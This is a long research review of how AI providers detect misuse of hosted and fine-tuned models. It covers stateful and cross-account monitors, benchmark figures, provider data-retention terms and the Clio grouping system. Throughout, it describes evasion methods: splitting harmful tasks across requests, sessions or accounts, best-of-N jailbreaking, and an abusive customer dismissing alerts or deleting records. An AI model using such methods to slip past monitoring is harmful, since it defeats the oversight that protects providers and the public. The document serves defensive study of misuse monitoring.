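To measure detectability, the researchers created harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones by taking questions that strong models readily answer and splitting them in the same way. Telling these two sets apart is much harder than telling biology questions from recipes. They scored the monitors by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard, a ready-made monitor that checks one request at a time, scored only 0.60 on split tasks, rising to 0.76 after the researchers trained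 it on examples of the attack.

The stateful monitor scores every request a user has sent, across all sessions, and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then reads these together and decides whether the user, rather than any single request, is harmful. Because the monitor keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent, a long run of ordinary requests does not erase the earlier evidence.

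Each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 requests. Honest users made only harmless requests, while harmful users made harmful ones at a rate that the researchers varied. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, adding the memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With Llama Guard, which is smaller and specially trained, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how well the reader connects requests with one another, and current models would probably do better than either.

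The table below shows the precision of both approaches when set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Share of requests that were harmful | Precision, single-request check | Precision, stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Memory helped most when harmful requests were rare, but more than four in five flags were still wrong. The last row is hard to interpret because, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, most harmful users with 400 requests would not have sent a harmful one, so there would be nothing to detect unless the histories were longer. The false positive rates listed in the study are 100% minus the precision, so they give the share of flags that were wrong. A provider needs to know the share of honest users who would be flagged, which these rates don't measure.

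Conditions also favoured the defender, because the researchers trained Llama Guard on a fifth of the requests from the same attack generator. Even so, they found that splitting a task can often defeat such monitors.

### Choosing what to remember

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether it is safest to give the monitor the user's whole history. The test used 54 synthetic scenarios, each a series of sessions with an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools). Of these, 26 contained an attack spread over many sessions, 14 were plainly harmless, and 14 were harmless but looked suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios from single sessions, from the full log, or from a memory of up to 50 messages that stood out as surprising. In a second version of the test, another model reworded the attacks to make individual sessions look innocent.

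| What Claude read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, suspicious-looking scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The full log did no better than single sessions at catching attacks, probably because ordinary messages diluted the evidence. Lack of space was not the reason, since even the longest log took up less than 15% of what Claude could read at once. The test is so small that a single scenario changes the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, warns against reading the results as rates for real traffic.

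A running score is a form of memory that takes fewer computing resources. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) explains why averaging the risk scores in a conversation works badly. An average can never exceed its highest value, so twenty mildly suspicious messages score no higher than one. The proposed formula instead adds the highest risk, how persistently risk appears, and how many kinds of risk there are. On 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.20%.

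The harmless conversations in that test were real chats with ordinary models, but the 588 attacks came from a collection of adversarial prompts. Attacks made up 5.5% of all the conversations, and at that share about four in five of the monitor's flags would be correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about 7% of its flags would be correct.

A monitor that remembers earlier requests may also detect harm too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, each a single conversation with an agent. Their own monitors, which assess the agent's actions, distinguished harmful split tasks from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95. But every monitor did poorly on split tasks when the researchers checked whether the first flag came after the agent had committed to something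 harmful and before it had achieved the attacker's goal.

A late flag is nearly useless to a provider trying to stop stolen data from leaving a network, but it may be good enough for shutting down a custom model that has been producing fake reviews for a month.

### Looking across accounts

A monitor that keeps a separate memory for each user will miss a task that someone spreads over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that combines evidence across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then computes an embedding of the request and groups it with similar ones from any account. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse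 the new one. This review is rare, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless transcripts of coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, however late.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
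| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor was better in both settings, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even in this test, a 1.47% refusal rate would affect about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the total of 272 harmful ones.

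Six people who could see the monitor's inner workings then spent two months attacking it. One weakness they found was that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. The researchers addressed this in the final design. The monitor also caught people trying to talk the model out of its refusals, because they reused similar wording even after switching accounts.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, took background traffic from a public collection of real chats with ordinary models and counted each scrambled network address as one account. Khilar added simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts jointly copied a model, each sending no more requests than a typical user. The monitor read only the prompts and looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together more than those of ordinary user groups had in past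 weeks.

In 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside until the design was final, the monitor caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught essentially none. The 2% is a rough estimate because it comes from few weeks. Khilar calculates that even zero false alarms in 24 weeks could not rule out a true rate of about 12%.

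Khilar also ran the MMD test that Liu and colleagues used. It was set to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks but did so in 11.6%, far above the rate in the original test. The set-ups differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that tests in which honest traffic never drifts make monitors look much more reliable than they are.

Honest users also coordinate. Students share a homework deadline, and a company may run the same script from several accounts. Khilar simulated honest groups that put a standard set of maths questions to the model from 3 or 10 accounts. These groups triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the copying campaigns did.

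The campaigns in the main tests were also unrealistically large. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under observation, whereas a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up only 0.05%. When campaigns made up 2.5% or less, no monitor that Khilar tried combined useful detection with an acceptable false alarm rate.

The method may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar identified 30% of a campaign's accounts in advance, those accounts' prompts led to 96% to 100% of all the accounts in the campaign. The test assumed a known campaign size and used an alarm level chosen with hindsight, so a provider should expect to find a smaller share. A provider that had already linked a few accounts through a shared payment card could still use their prompts to look for others.

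### Applying the results to custom models

No published experiment appears to have monitored the live traffic of fine-tuned models. In the closest work, Egler and colleagues audited models before deployment, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a *probe*, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of harm. The probe scores one prompt or one training file at a time, but a stateful monitor could use those scores to select which requests to remember.

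Abuse could be easier to find on a custom model because its purpose is narrow. According to Khilar, a monitor can pick out a campaign only when no group of honest users looks equally unusual. Honest users of a general chat service might be doing almost anything, but a model that sorts insurance claims should have few honest groups with unusual interests, so a group of end users writing romance scams would stand out. On such a model, a memory that stores surprising messages, like the one Azarafrooz tested, should also collect fewer irrelevant ones.

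But a narrow baseline helps little if the abuse resembles the model's normal work. Suppose a security company fine-tunes a model to explain how break-ins happen. The company's legitimate requests would fill all 30 places in the memory that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues designed, and a burglar's questions would look much the same. The provider could lower the scores of requests that match the training file, but this would also lower the scores for a customer who supplied a misleading file.

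Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every request to one user. For a custom model, the provider can trace requests to the customer, but it can't tell end users apart unless the customer supplies safety identifiers. Without those identifiers, the 30 most suspicious requests might come from 30 unrelated people, and a language model reading them together could wrongly treat them as parts of one plan.

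A provider could test much of this on its own records. It could mix stored traffic from custom models it has shut down for abuse with traffic from honest customers, in realistic proportions, and run these monitors on the result. All the traffic would be real, but the sample would lean towards abuse that existing checks already catch. Outside researchers can't run this test unless a provider shares the data.

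## Provider documentation: what is monitored and how long data are kept

The monitors in these experiments could reread earlier requests. Whether a real provider can do so depends on its terms. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish terms that set out what they store, for how long and who may look at it. These terms are good evidence of what a provider allows itself to do, but weaker evidence of how well its monitoring works, because none includes a detection rate or a false positive rate. Most were written with ordinary models in mind, and several don't mention custom models.

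### Microsoft: from a flagged prompt to a suspended account

Microsoft's description is the most detailed. Classifiers first check prompts and answers and assign a severity level to any harmful content. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use. Microsoft says the score reflects how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional, and how the pattern is developing. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) count as a sign of intent. A customer who makes twenty such attempts should therefore score higher than a newspaper whose staff occasionally paste in a story about violence.

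If the score is high enough, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample, and the monitoring system does not store the text. A Microsoft employee may take over if the automated result is too uncertain. Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for human review in a separate store, divided by customer, but does not say how long it keeps them. Reviewers need a manager's approval, look up individual requests by ID number, and can open only content that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern.

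Once the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or repeated, the customer may not get that chance, and Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

All the signals Microsoft names are based on the classifiers' results for single requests or on attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. They should work against someone whose requests are repeatedly flagged, but five thousand fake restaurant reviews, each harmless by itself, would produce none of these signals. Microsoft presents its list as examples, so it may also watch for changes in topic or volume, but it doesn't mention either.

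The real-time filters explicitly cover base and fine-tuned models. Microsoft describes its pattern scoring as a feature of the same group of models, so it presumably covers fine-tuned models too.

Custom models also go through two checks before deployment. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan of the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, followed by a simulated conversation that tests the finished model for the same categories. These categories don't include fraud or propaganda. If the file or the model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and doesn't charge for the job. This feedback helps honest customers correct mistakes, but it could also help abusive customers adjust the file until it passes.

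Microsoft logs only whether the model may be deployed, not its test score, so anyone monitoring models later can't use the score to watch those that barely passed more closely. The training file stays in the customer's storage area, and the customer can delete it at any time. To use the file as a baseline, Microsoft would have to save a summary before the customer deletes it, and its documentation doesn't mention one.

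Customers that handle highly sensitive records can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft does not store their text for review or let employees read it. Automated systems may still examine each prompt and answer as it passes through. If these systems detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate under this arrangement. Customers can confirm that storage is off because a setting called ContentLogging then appears with the value "false". An abusive customer would therefore know that no reviewer could go back through its earlier requests. However, customers must meet extra eligibility criteria to use the arrangement, which probably excludes most people who open an account to commit fraud.

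### Amazon: two versions of the same page

Amazon's terms for Bedrock changed during 2026. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described an automated system in which no human reviewed prompts or answers and AWS stored neither. Classifiers labelled harmful content, and AWS used the results to find recurring behaviour. AWS could share those results, but not the prompts or answers, with the company that made the model.

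The June version is also one of the few provider documents that mention custom models. AWS stated that it "may" run its classifiers on models fine-tuned through Bedrock, which allows it to run them but doesn't commit it to doing so. It also runs automated tests on the results of fine-tuning jobs. If a model's answers break the original model maker's terms, the job fails and AWS may still bill the customer.

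By October, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* included storage and human review for some models:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps | Human review by AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Not mentioned |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Possible for flagged traffic |

AWS does not share this stored text with OpenAI or Anthropic. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention on the OpenAI models, and some also have it on the two Claude models until 31 December 2026. The October text does not list Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, but Anthropic requires 30-day retention for that model on every platform.

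The October version lacks the sentence about fine-tuned models, but this doesn't show that AWS has stopped checking them. Some of the differences may be regional, because the October text comes from the guide for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud and AWS warns that its services vary by region. AWS has confirmed that its classifiers may cover custom models, but not that it stores their traffic or lets anyone read it.

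The procedure for suspected abuse is much the same in both versions. AWS emails the account holder to ask how they are using Bedrock and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or doesn't comply. An honest customer with an outdated contact address could lose access without seeing the email.

### Google and OpenAI

Google keeps text for longer. According to its *Abuse monitoring* documentation, which covers the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, it keeps prompts, any context supplied with them, and answers for 55 days. Automated systems scan this material for breaches of Google's policy, and authorised employees may review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. A project here is one customer's application, so Google looks at patterns of activity as well as individual requests, but it doesn't explain how it measures those patterns.

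Google may respond by emailing the customer, temporarily limiting use, suspending access or, for serious violations, closing the account. Suspension and closure notices include an appeal link. Google's page doesn't mention fine-tuned models.

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier results. Approved customers can choose between two exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention. Both keep the customer's content out of the logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. Zero Data Retention also stops some API features from saving answers. In return for either exemption, the customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

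Customers sometimes choose an exemption for reasons other than secrecy. For example, OpenAI requires one for any customer who wants data stored in Japan or the United Kingdom, so a company that only wanted local storage would also keep its text out of the monitoring logs.

OpenAI's data retention terms differ between training a custom model and using it. Zero data retention does not cover fine-tuning jobs or uploaded files, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them. But customers send requests to a finished custom model through the ordinary chat interface, which zero data retention does cover, and OpenAI lists no exception for fine-tuned models. If those requests are covered, OpenAI could have a customer's training file as a baseline but no prompts to compare with it.

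### Why looking across requests needs stored data

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider still has the metadata it needs for billing, so it can apply a test such as CUSUM to the number of requests per day. It may also keep the results of single-request checks. Anthropic, for example, keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. In late November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* also allowed it to keep the text of a flagged conversation for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer had.

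So a provider can still catch a customer whose requests repeatedly look harmful. Requests that look harmless until someone reads them together are harder to catch. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and later, in another, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. If a classifier passes both requests and the provider then deletes the text, the only record is of two harmless requests, and a stateful monitor can't reconsider the first in light of the second.

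Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. To recognise the later versions as near-duplicates, a monitor needs the wording of the earlier ones or at least their embeddings. A provider could keep only the embeddings, but these reveal a good deal about what a customer asked, and a customer who had paid for zero data retention might reasonably object. Another compromise is to store summaries of groups of conversations, as Anthropic's Clio system does.

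Even where the provider keeps text, 30 days may not be enough for a custom model that gets few requests. At 20 requests a day, even Google's 55 days wouldn't fill one of the windows in Liu and colleagues' main tests of MMD. If a model's use had drifted over 40 weeks, the provider also couldn't reread the original requests. It could still measure the drift if it had saved each topic's weekly share of requests. Those figures take up almost no space and contain no customer text.

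### The 2026 dispute

Anthropic was the first to make storage compulsory. From 9 June 2026 it required 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them.

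In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would let OpenAI look for patterns across requests without its staff being able to read the requests.

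The customer can keep the text on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on the customer's behalf, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems analyse related requests together and send OpenAI a short signal giving the category and severity of any risk they find, while the customer gets the full alert.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers helped develop it. Many accepted the case for monitoring but were bound by rules about who could see legal, medical or financial information. The customer therefore stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic.

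The system entered public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), published that week. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes how it works. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally does 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

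Each alert becomes a "Safety Case", a record that lists the type of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged conversations. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads those conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
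|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which a cloud company may run |
| Who sees an alert | Approved reviewers, who can also read flagged text | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer in detail; Anthropic without the text |
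| Status | In force since 9 June | Previewed 19 August; in OpenAI's documentation by late November | Announced 1 September; public beta since 23 November |

OpenAI had planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November, its documentation offered the feature to approved customers, referred them to a setup guide, and cited an appendix of the white paper. The documentation also describes a version in which OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it.

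Despite their public dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed by the end of the year that some abuse is visible only across requests and that detecting it requires stored text. Both now let customers hold that text. They still differ in how they treat customers who want nothing stored anywhere. OpenAI still lists ordinary zero data retention as an option, although it reserves the right to withdraw particular models from it. Anthropic won't normally provide its Covered Models on those terms.

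As a temporary exception, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible organisations to use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications while they move to the new system. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage policy still apply, and it can withdraw the exception if organisations misuse it. But until they move, Anthropic can't include their traffic in the text-based search for patterns that it called essential.

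### When the customer is the abuser

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if the customer wants to stop the abuse, for example when an employee is misusing the company's account or someone has stolen its API key. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, whose security teams would presumably want to know.

Abuse is harder to detect when the customer is the abuser. Suppose a security consultancy is a front for an extortion gang, and the person who receives the alerts is a member of the gang. Its staff use a hosted model to plan break-ins, spreading the work over hundreds of requests that would each be normal for a real consultancy.

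Anthropic's documents show that it can still catch this customer under the 30-day rule. Its systems can analyse the requests together, and its reviewers can read flagged content without the customer's help. A possible weakness is that some customers can see a log of who has opened their data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* shows that the log lists "safety review" as the reason when reviewers open this content, and also records when Anthropic preserves content for an investigation. A gang with access to this log might realise that it was under investigation and move elsewhere.

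The gang could also split its requests between Anthropic's own platform and Bedrock. AWS doesn't share stored text with Anthropic, so neither company would have all the requests. The documents don't cover this case, but it follows from where each company keeps its data.

Private Safety Processing also passes the basic test because OpenAI gets its own signal and can use it to decide on enforcement, even if the gang ignores the alert. But OpenAI's staff can't read the requests to check whether the signal is right. If OpenAI suspended the account, the gang could appeal and would choose which material to share. It might send only a few genuine-looking client contracts and its most harmless-looking conversations.

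OpenAI has another option for such cases, called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can end zero data retention for a particular customer's use of a model, then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing, and careful abusers would stop at that point. The change also wouldn't recover earlier text that OpenAI had never been able to read.

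Anthropic's September announcement describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as sending flags directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert, so it at least knows that its software has found something. Without that alert, the gang could mark every Safety Case as a false alarm without Anthropic knowing that anything had been flagged.

Anthropic's next step is less certain. It could notice that one customer had dismissed all nine alerts it received in a month, and reasonably ask why, but its announcement does not describe such a procedure or set a number of alerts that would lead to suspension. Anthropic points out that a human reviewer adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but here the reviewer works for the gang and has good reason to clear true positives too.

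The customer also controls the storage, so it might be able to tamper with the records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that the safety records are sealed in a format the customer's staff can't read directly. That should make it hard to find and remove only the incriminating ones. The gang might still delete a whole batch or disable the encryption key. A provider could detect this by comparing the number of stored records with the number of requests it billed, though neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

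In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these designs. All three are worse when the customer is dishonest. Tetali also discusses remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another which software it is running. This could assure OpenAI or Anthropic that the customer hadn't altered the detection software, but it couldn't show whether the consultancy's clients were real.

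A gang with several customer accounts would be even harder to catch. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a monitor that groups similar requests from any account, which is possible only if one system can read them all. Under the new designs, each customer's records may be stored separately under different keys. Both companies mention misuse across accounts as a reason for monitoring, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' records. The provider could still link the accounts through metadata such as payment details.

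A provider that gets its own alert can still detect an abusive customer, but it loses most of its ability to check whether the alert is correct. This is serious if most alerts are wrong, as they were in the covert-misuse benchmark even with the text available. The provider would then suspend many honest customers if it acted on every alert, but waiting for several alerts would give abusive ones more time.

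Eligibility rules reduce the risk somewhat. OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention individually, and Anthropic offers its system only to eligible organisations. A fraudster with a new account and a prepaid card would normally remain under the ordinary terms, where the provider keeps the text. The designs are most vulnerable to abuse by an established company, which is probably rare but could do a lot of damage.

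What a provider scans for may matter more for everyday abuse. Anthropic's announcement lists offensive cyber capabilities, biological weapons and stolen credentials among the targets of its scans. It mentions fraud as a common form of misuse but not as a target. A customer producing fake reviews might therefore never trigger an alert.

### Do these rules cover custom models?

Only Microsoft's and Amazon's documents explicitly describe checks on the traffic of custom models, and Amazon's wording is conditional. For the rest, the answer depends on how far general terms extend:

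| Provider | What the documents establish | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Filters check the traffic of custom models, and each model undergoes safety tests before deployment | Pattern scoring and human review cover custom models too |
| Amazon | Classifiers may check custom models, according to the June text | AWS still does this where the October text applies |
| Google | Nothing specific to custom models | The 55-day rule would cover a custom model served through the Gemini API |
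| OpenAI | Zero data retention does not cover fine-tuning jobs or training files | Requests to the finished model follow the ordinary chat rules |
| Anthropic | The 30-day rule covers six named models, none of them a customer's own | A fine-tuned version of one of the six would come under the rule |

The Anthropic row is largely hypothetical, since the company's published list of API features does not include fine-tuning. Private Safety Processing was a response to concerns about OpenAI's newest models, but OpenAI's customers can fine-tune only older models that the company will soon retire. The 2026 dispute has therefore had little practical effect on custom models so far. It would matter more if a provider let banks or hospitals fine-tune its most capable models, since they are the customers most likely to insist on holding their own records.

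In that case the training file might partly make up for the loss of access to prompts. OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover training files, and the December version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* also excludes uploaded files from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A provider could therefore have a readable copy of the file while the customer held the sealed requests. The automated scan could compare the two and report only how far they differed. If a bank's model for summarising loan applications began writing to strangers about cryptocurrency, the provider would learn, without reading any loan applications, that the model's use had changed.

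## A study of real traffic: grouping conversations while protecting privacy

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) is the fullest public account of a provider searching its own traffic for patterns. It describes a system that groups conversations with Claude by subject, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations. The published results come from ordinary consumer accounts, not fine-tuned models. Anthropic has since changed the system and renamed it Anthropic Insights, so the 2024 figures describe an earlier version.

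### How Clio groups conversations

Clio first extracts several attributes from each conversation. A simple program can count the messages, while a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) identifies the language and summarises in at most two sentences what the user wanted. Another program turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers.

The embeddings are then grouped with *k-means*, a standard method that starts with a chosen number of centre points, *k*. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could help someone work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

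Next, a larger model reads 50 summaries from each group, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and short description that set the group apart. Finally, Claude sorts the groups into broader ones, then into still broader ones, until a few dozen remain at the top. In one example from a public collection of chats, a request for a caption to promote a video about small-business marketing went into a group for social media captions, where a propagandist's requests for captions could easily end up too. That group belonged to a larger one for social media content, which in turn belonged to digital marketing.

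Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarises conversations leaves out private details.
2. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes the groups also leaves out private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The first layer removes some details that would help detect abuse. The instructions for the summaries rule out all proper nouns, so a summary of a message that impersonates a particular bank would omit the bank's name.

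### How well it worked in tests

To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers partly attributed this to Claude's evasiveness, which affected the summaries and the quality of the test chats.

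The lower figure is more relevant to abuse, though neither test resembles a search for something unexpected. The researchers gave Clio the list of subjects, which averaged about a thousand chats each. A scheme that nobody has thought of and that appears in only twenty chats would be much harder to find.

They also ran a privacy audit on 5,000 real conversations, in which an AI model rated how easily the text could identify someone. The audit found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions, which are all an analyst normally sees. The rating model had scored 98% on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

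The estimated cost of processing 100,000 conversations was $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising them. At that rate, monitoring a custom model with 1,000 conversations of similar length a day would cost the provider about 49 cents a day, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Abuse that single conversations did not show

Anthropic used Clio to uncover three kinds of abuse it might otherwise have missed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found an automated network producing spam to manipulate search results, and banned it.

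In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the third case, several accounts with a large amount of suspicious traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

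Several of these schemes varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text. Clio still grouped the conversations together because it compares their meaning.

In each case Clio supplied only the lead. A small number of authorised staff then read conversations and investigated the accounts, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on a group alone. The cases show that grouping can reveal hidden abuse in real traffic, but they don't establish what share of abuse it detects. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts were involved, how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, or how much abuse Clio missed.

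They also all involved more than one account. The closest equivalent for custom models would be a person who fine-tunes the same model under ten accounts to keep the volume on each one low. Someone who runs one abusive model from one account wouldn't produce this pattern across accounts.

### What Clio revealed about Anthropic's filters

Anthropic also used Clio to check its single-request classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so groups with higher scores generally had a larger share flagged, but each measure accounted for only about half of the variation in the other.

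The disagreements were more informative than the average. The classifiers flagged some harmless groups too often:

- requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these contain so much personal information
- programming questions related to security or networking
- conversations about the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters

They flagged other groups too rarely and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

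The comparison treats Claude's score as the correct answer. In a check on 200 conversations, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good but leaves room for error. If Claude and the classifiers made the same mistakes, this method wouldn't reveal them.

This kind of over-flagging is a nuisance on a general chat service, where a job-seeker might trigger it once or twice, but it could be much worse for a custom model. If a recruitment company fine-tuned a model to improve CVs, nearly all its traffic would fall into a group that the classifiers wrongly flag. A provider that counted flags per customer might then rank the company among its worst offenders. Comparing the company's flag rate with that of other CV-writing models would show that it was not unusual.

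### Why the privacy version would miss a custom model

Clio has a research version and a safety version, and the safety version exists partly to analyse the behaviour of specific individuals or customers. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the research version never does this kind of analysis.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
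| Groups with few accounts | Discarded | Kept |
| Final check for private information | Yes | No |
| Link from a group to its accounts | No | Yes |
| Main protection for users | Aggregation | Limits on which staff can see the results |
| One customer's abusive custom model | Disappears or blends into a larger group | Can appear as a separate group |

The research version is unsuitable here because it requires each group to include a minimum number of accounts. A custom model normally belongs to one customer, so a million requests to it might still count as one account. If those requests formed their own group, the system would discard it, however many there were. If they resembled other customers' requests, they would join a larger group and nobody could tell which customer had sent them.

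Counting end users instead of customers would let a popular custom model pass the threshold. But the provider can't count end users unless the customer sends safety identifiers, and an abusive customer could invent any number of them.

The safety version avoids the problem by dropping the threshold, which is probably unavoidable for anyone who wants to find a single abusive customer. But small groups of conversations from honest customers also stay in the results, linked to their accounts. Without the threshold, those customers' privacy depends on how few employees can see the results and whether the company enforces its own rules, which outsiders can't easily check.

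Even the safety version has limits. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Sampling makes rare behaviour even harder to find. If a provider sampled one conversation in 100, a customer who sent 2,000 scam prompts would contribute only about 20 to the sample. With about 100 conversations per group, the size used in Clio's cost estimate, those 20 would probably be grouped with innocent conversations and go unnoticed.

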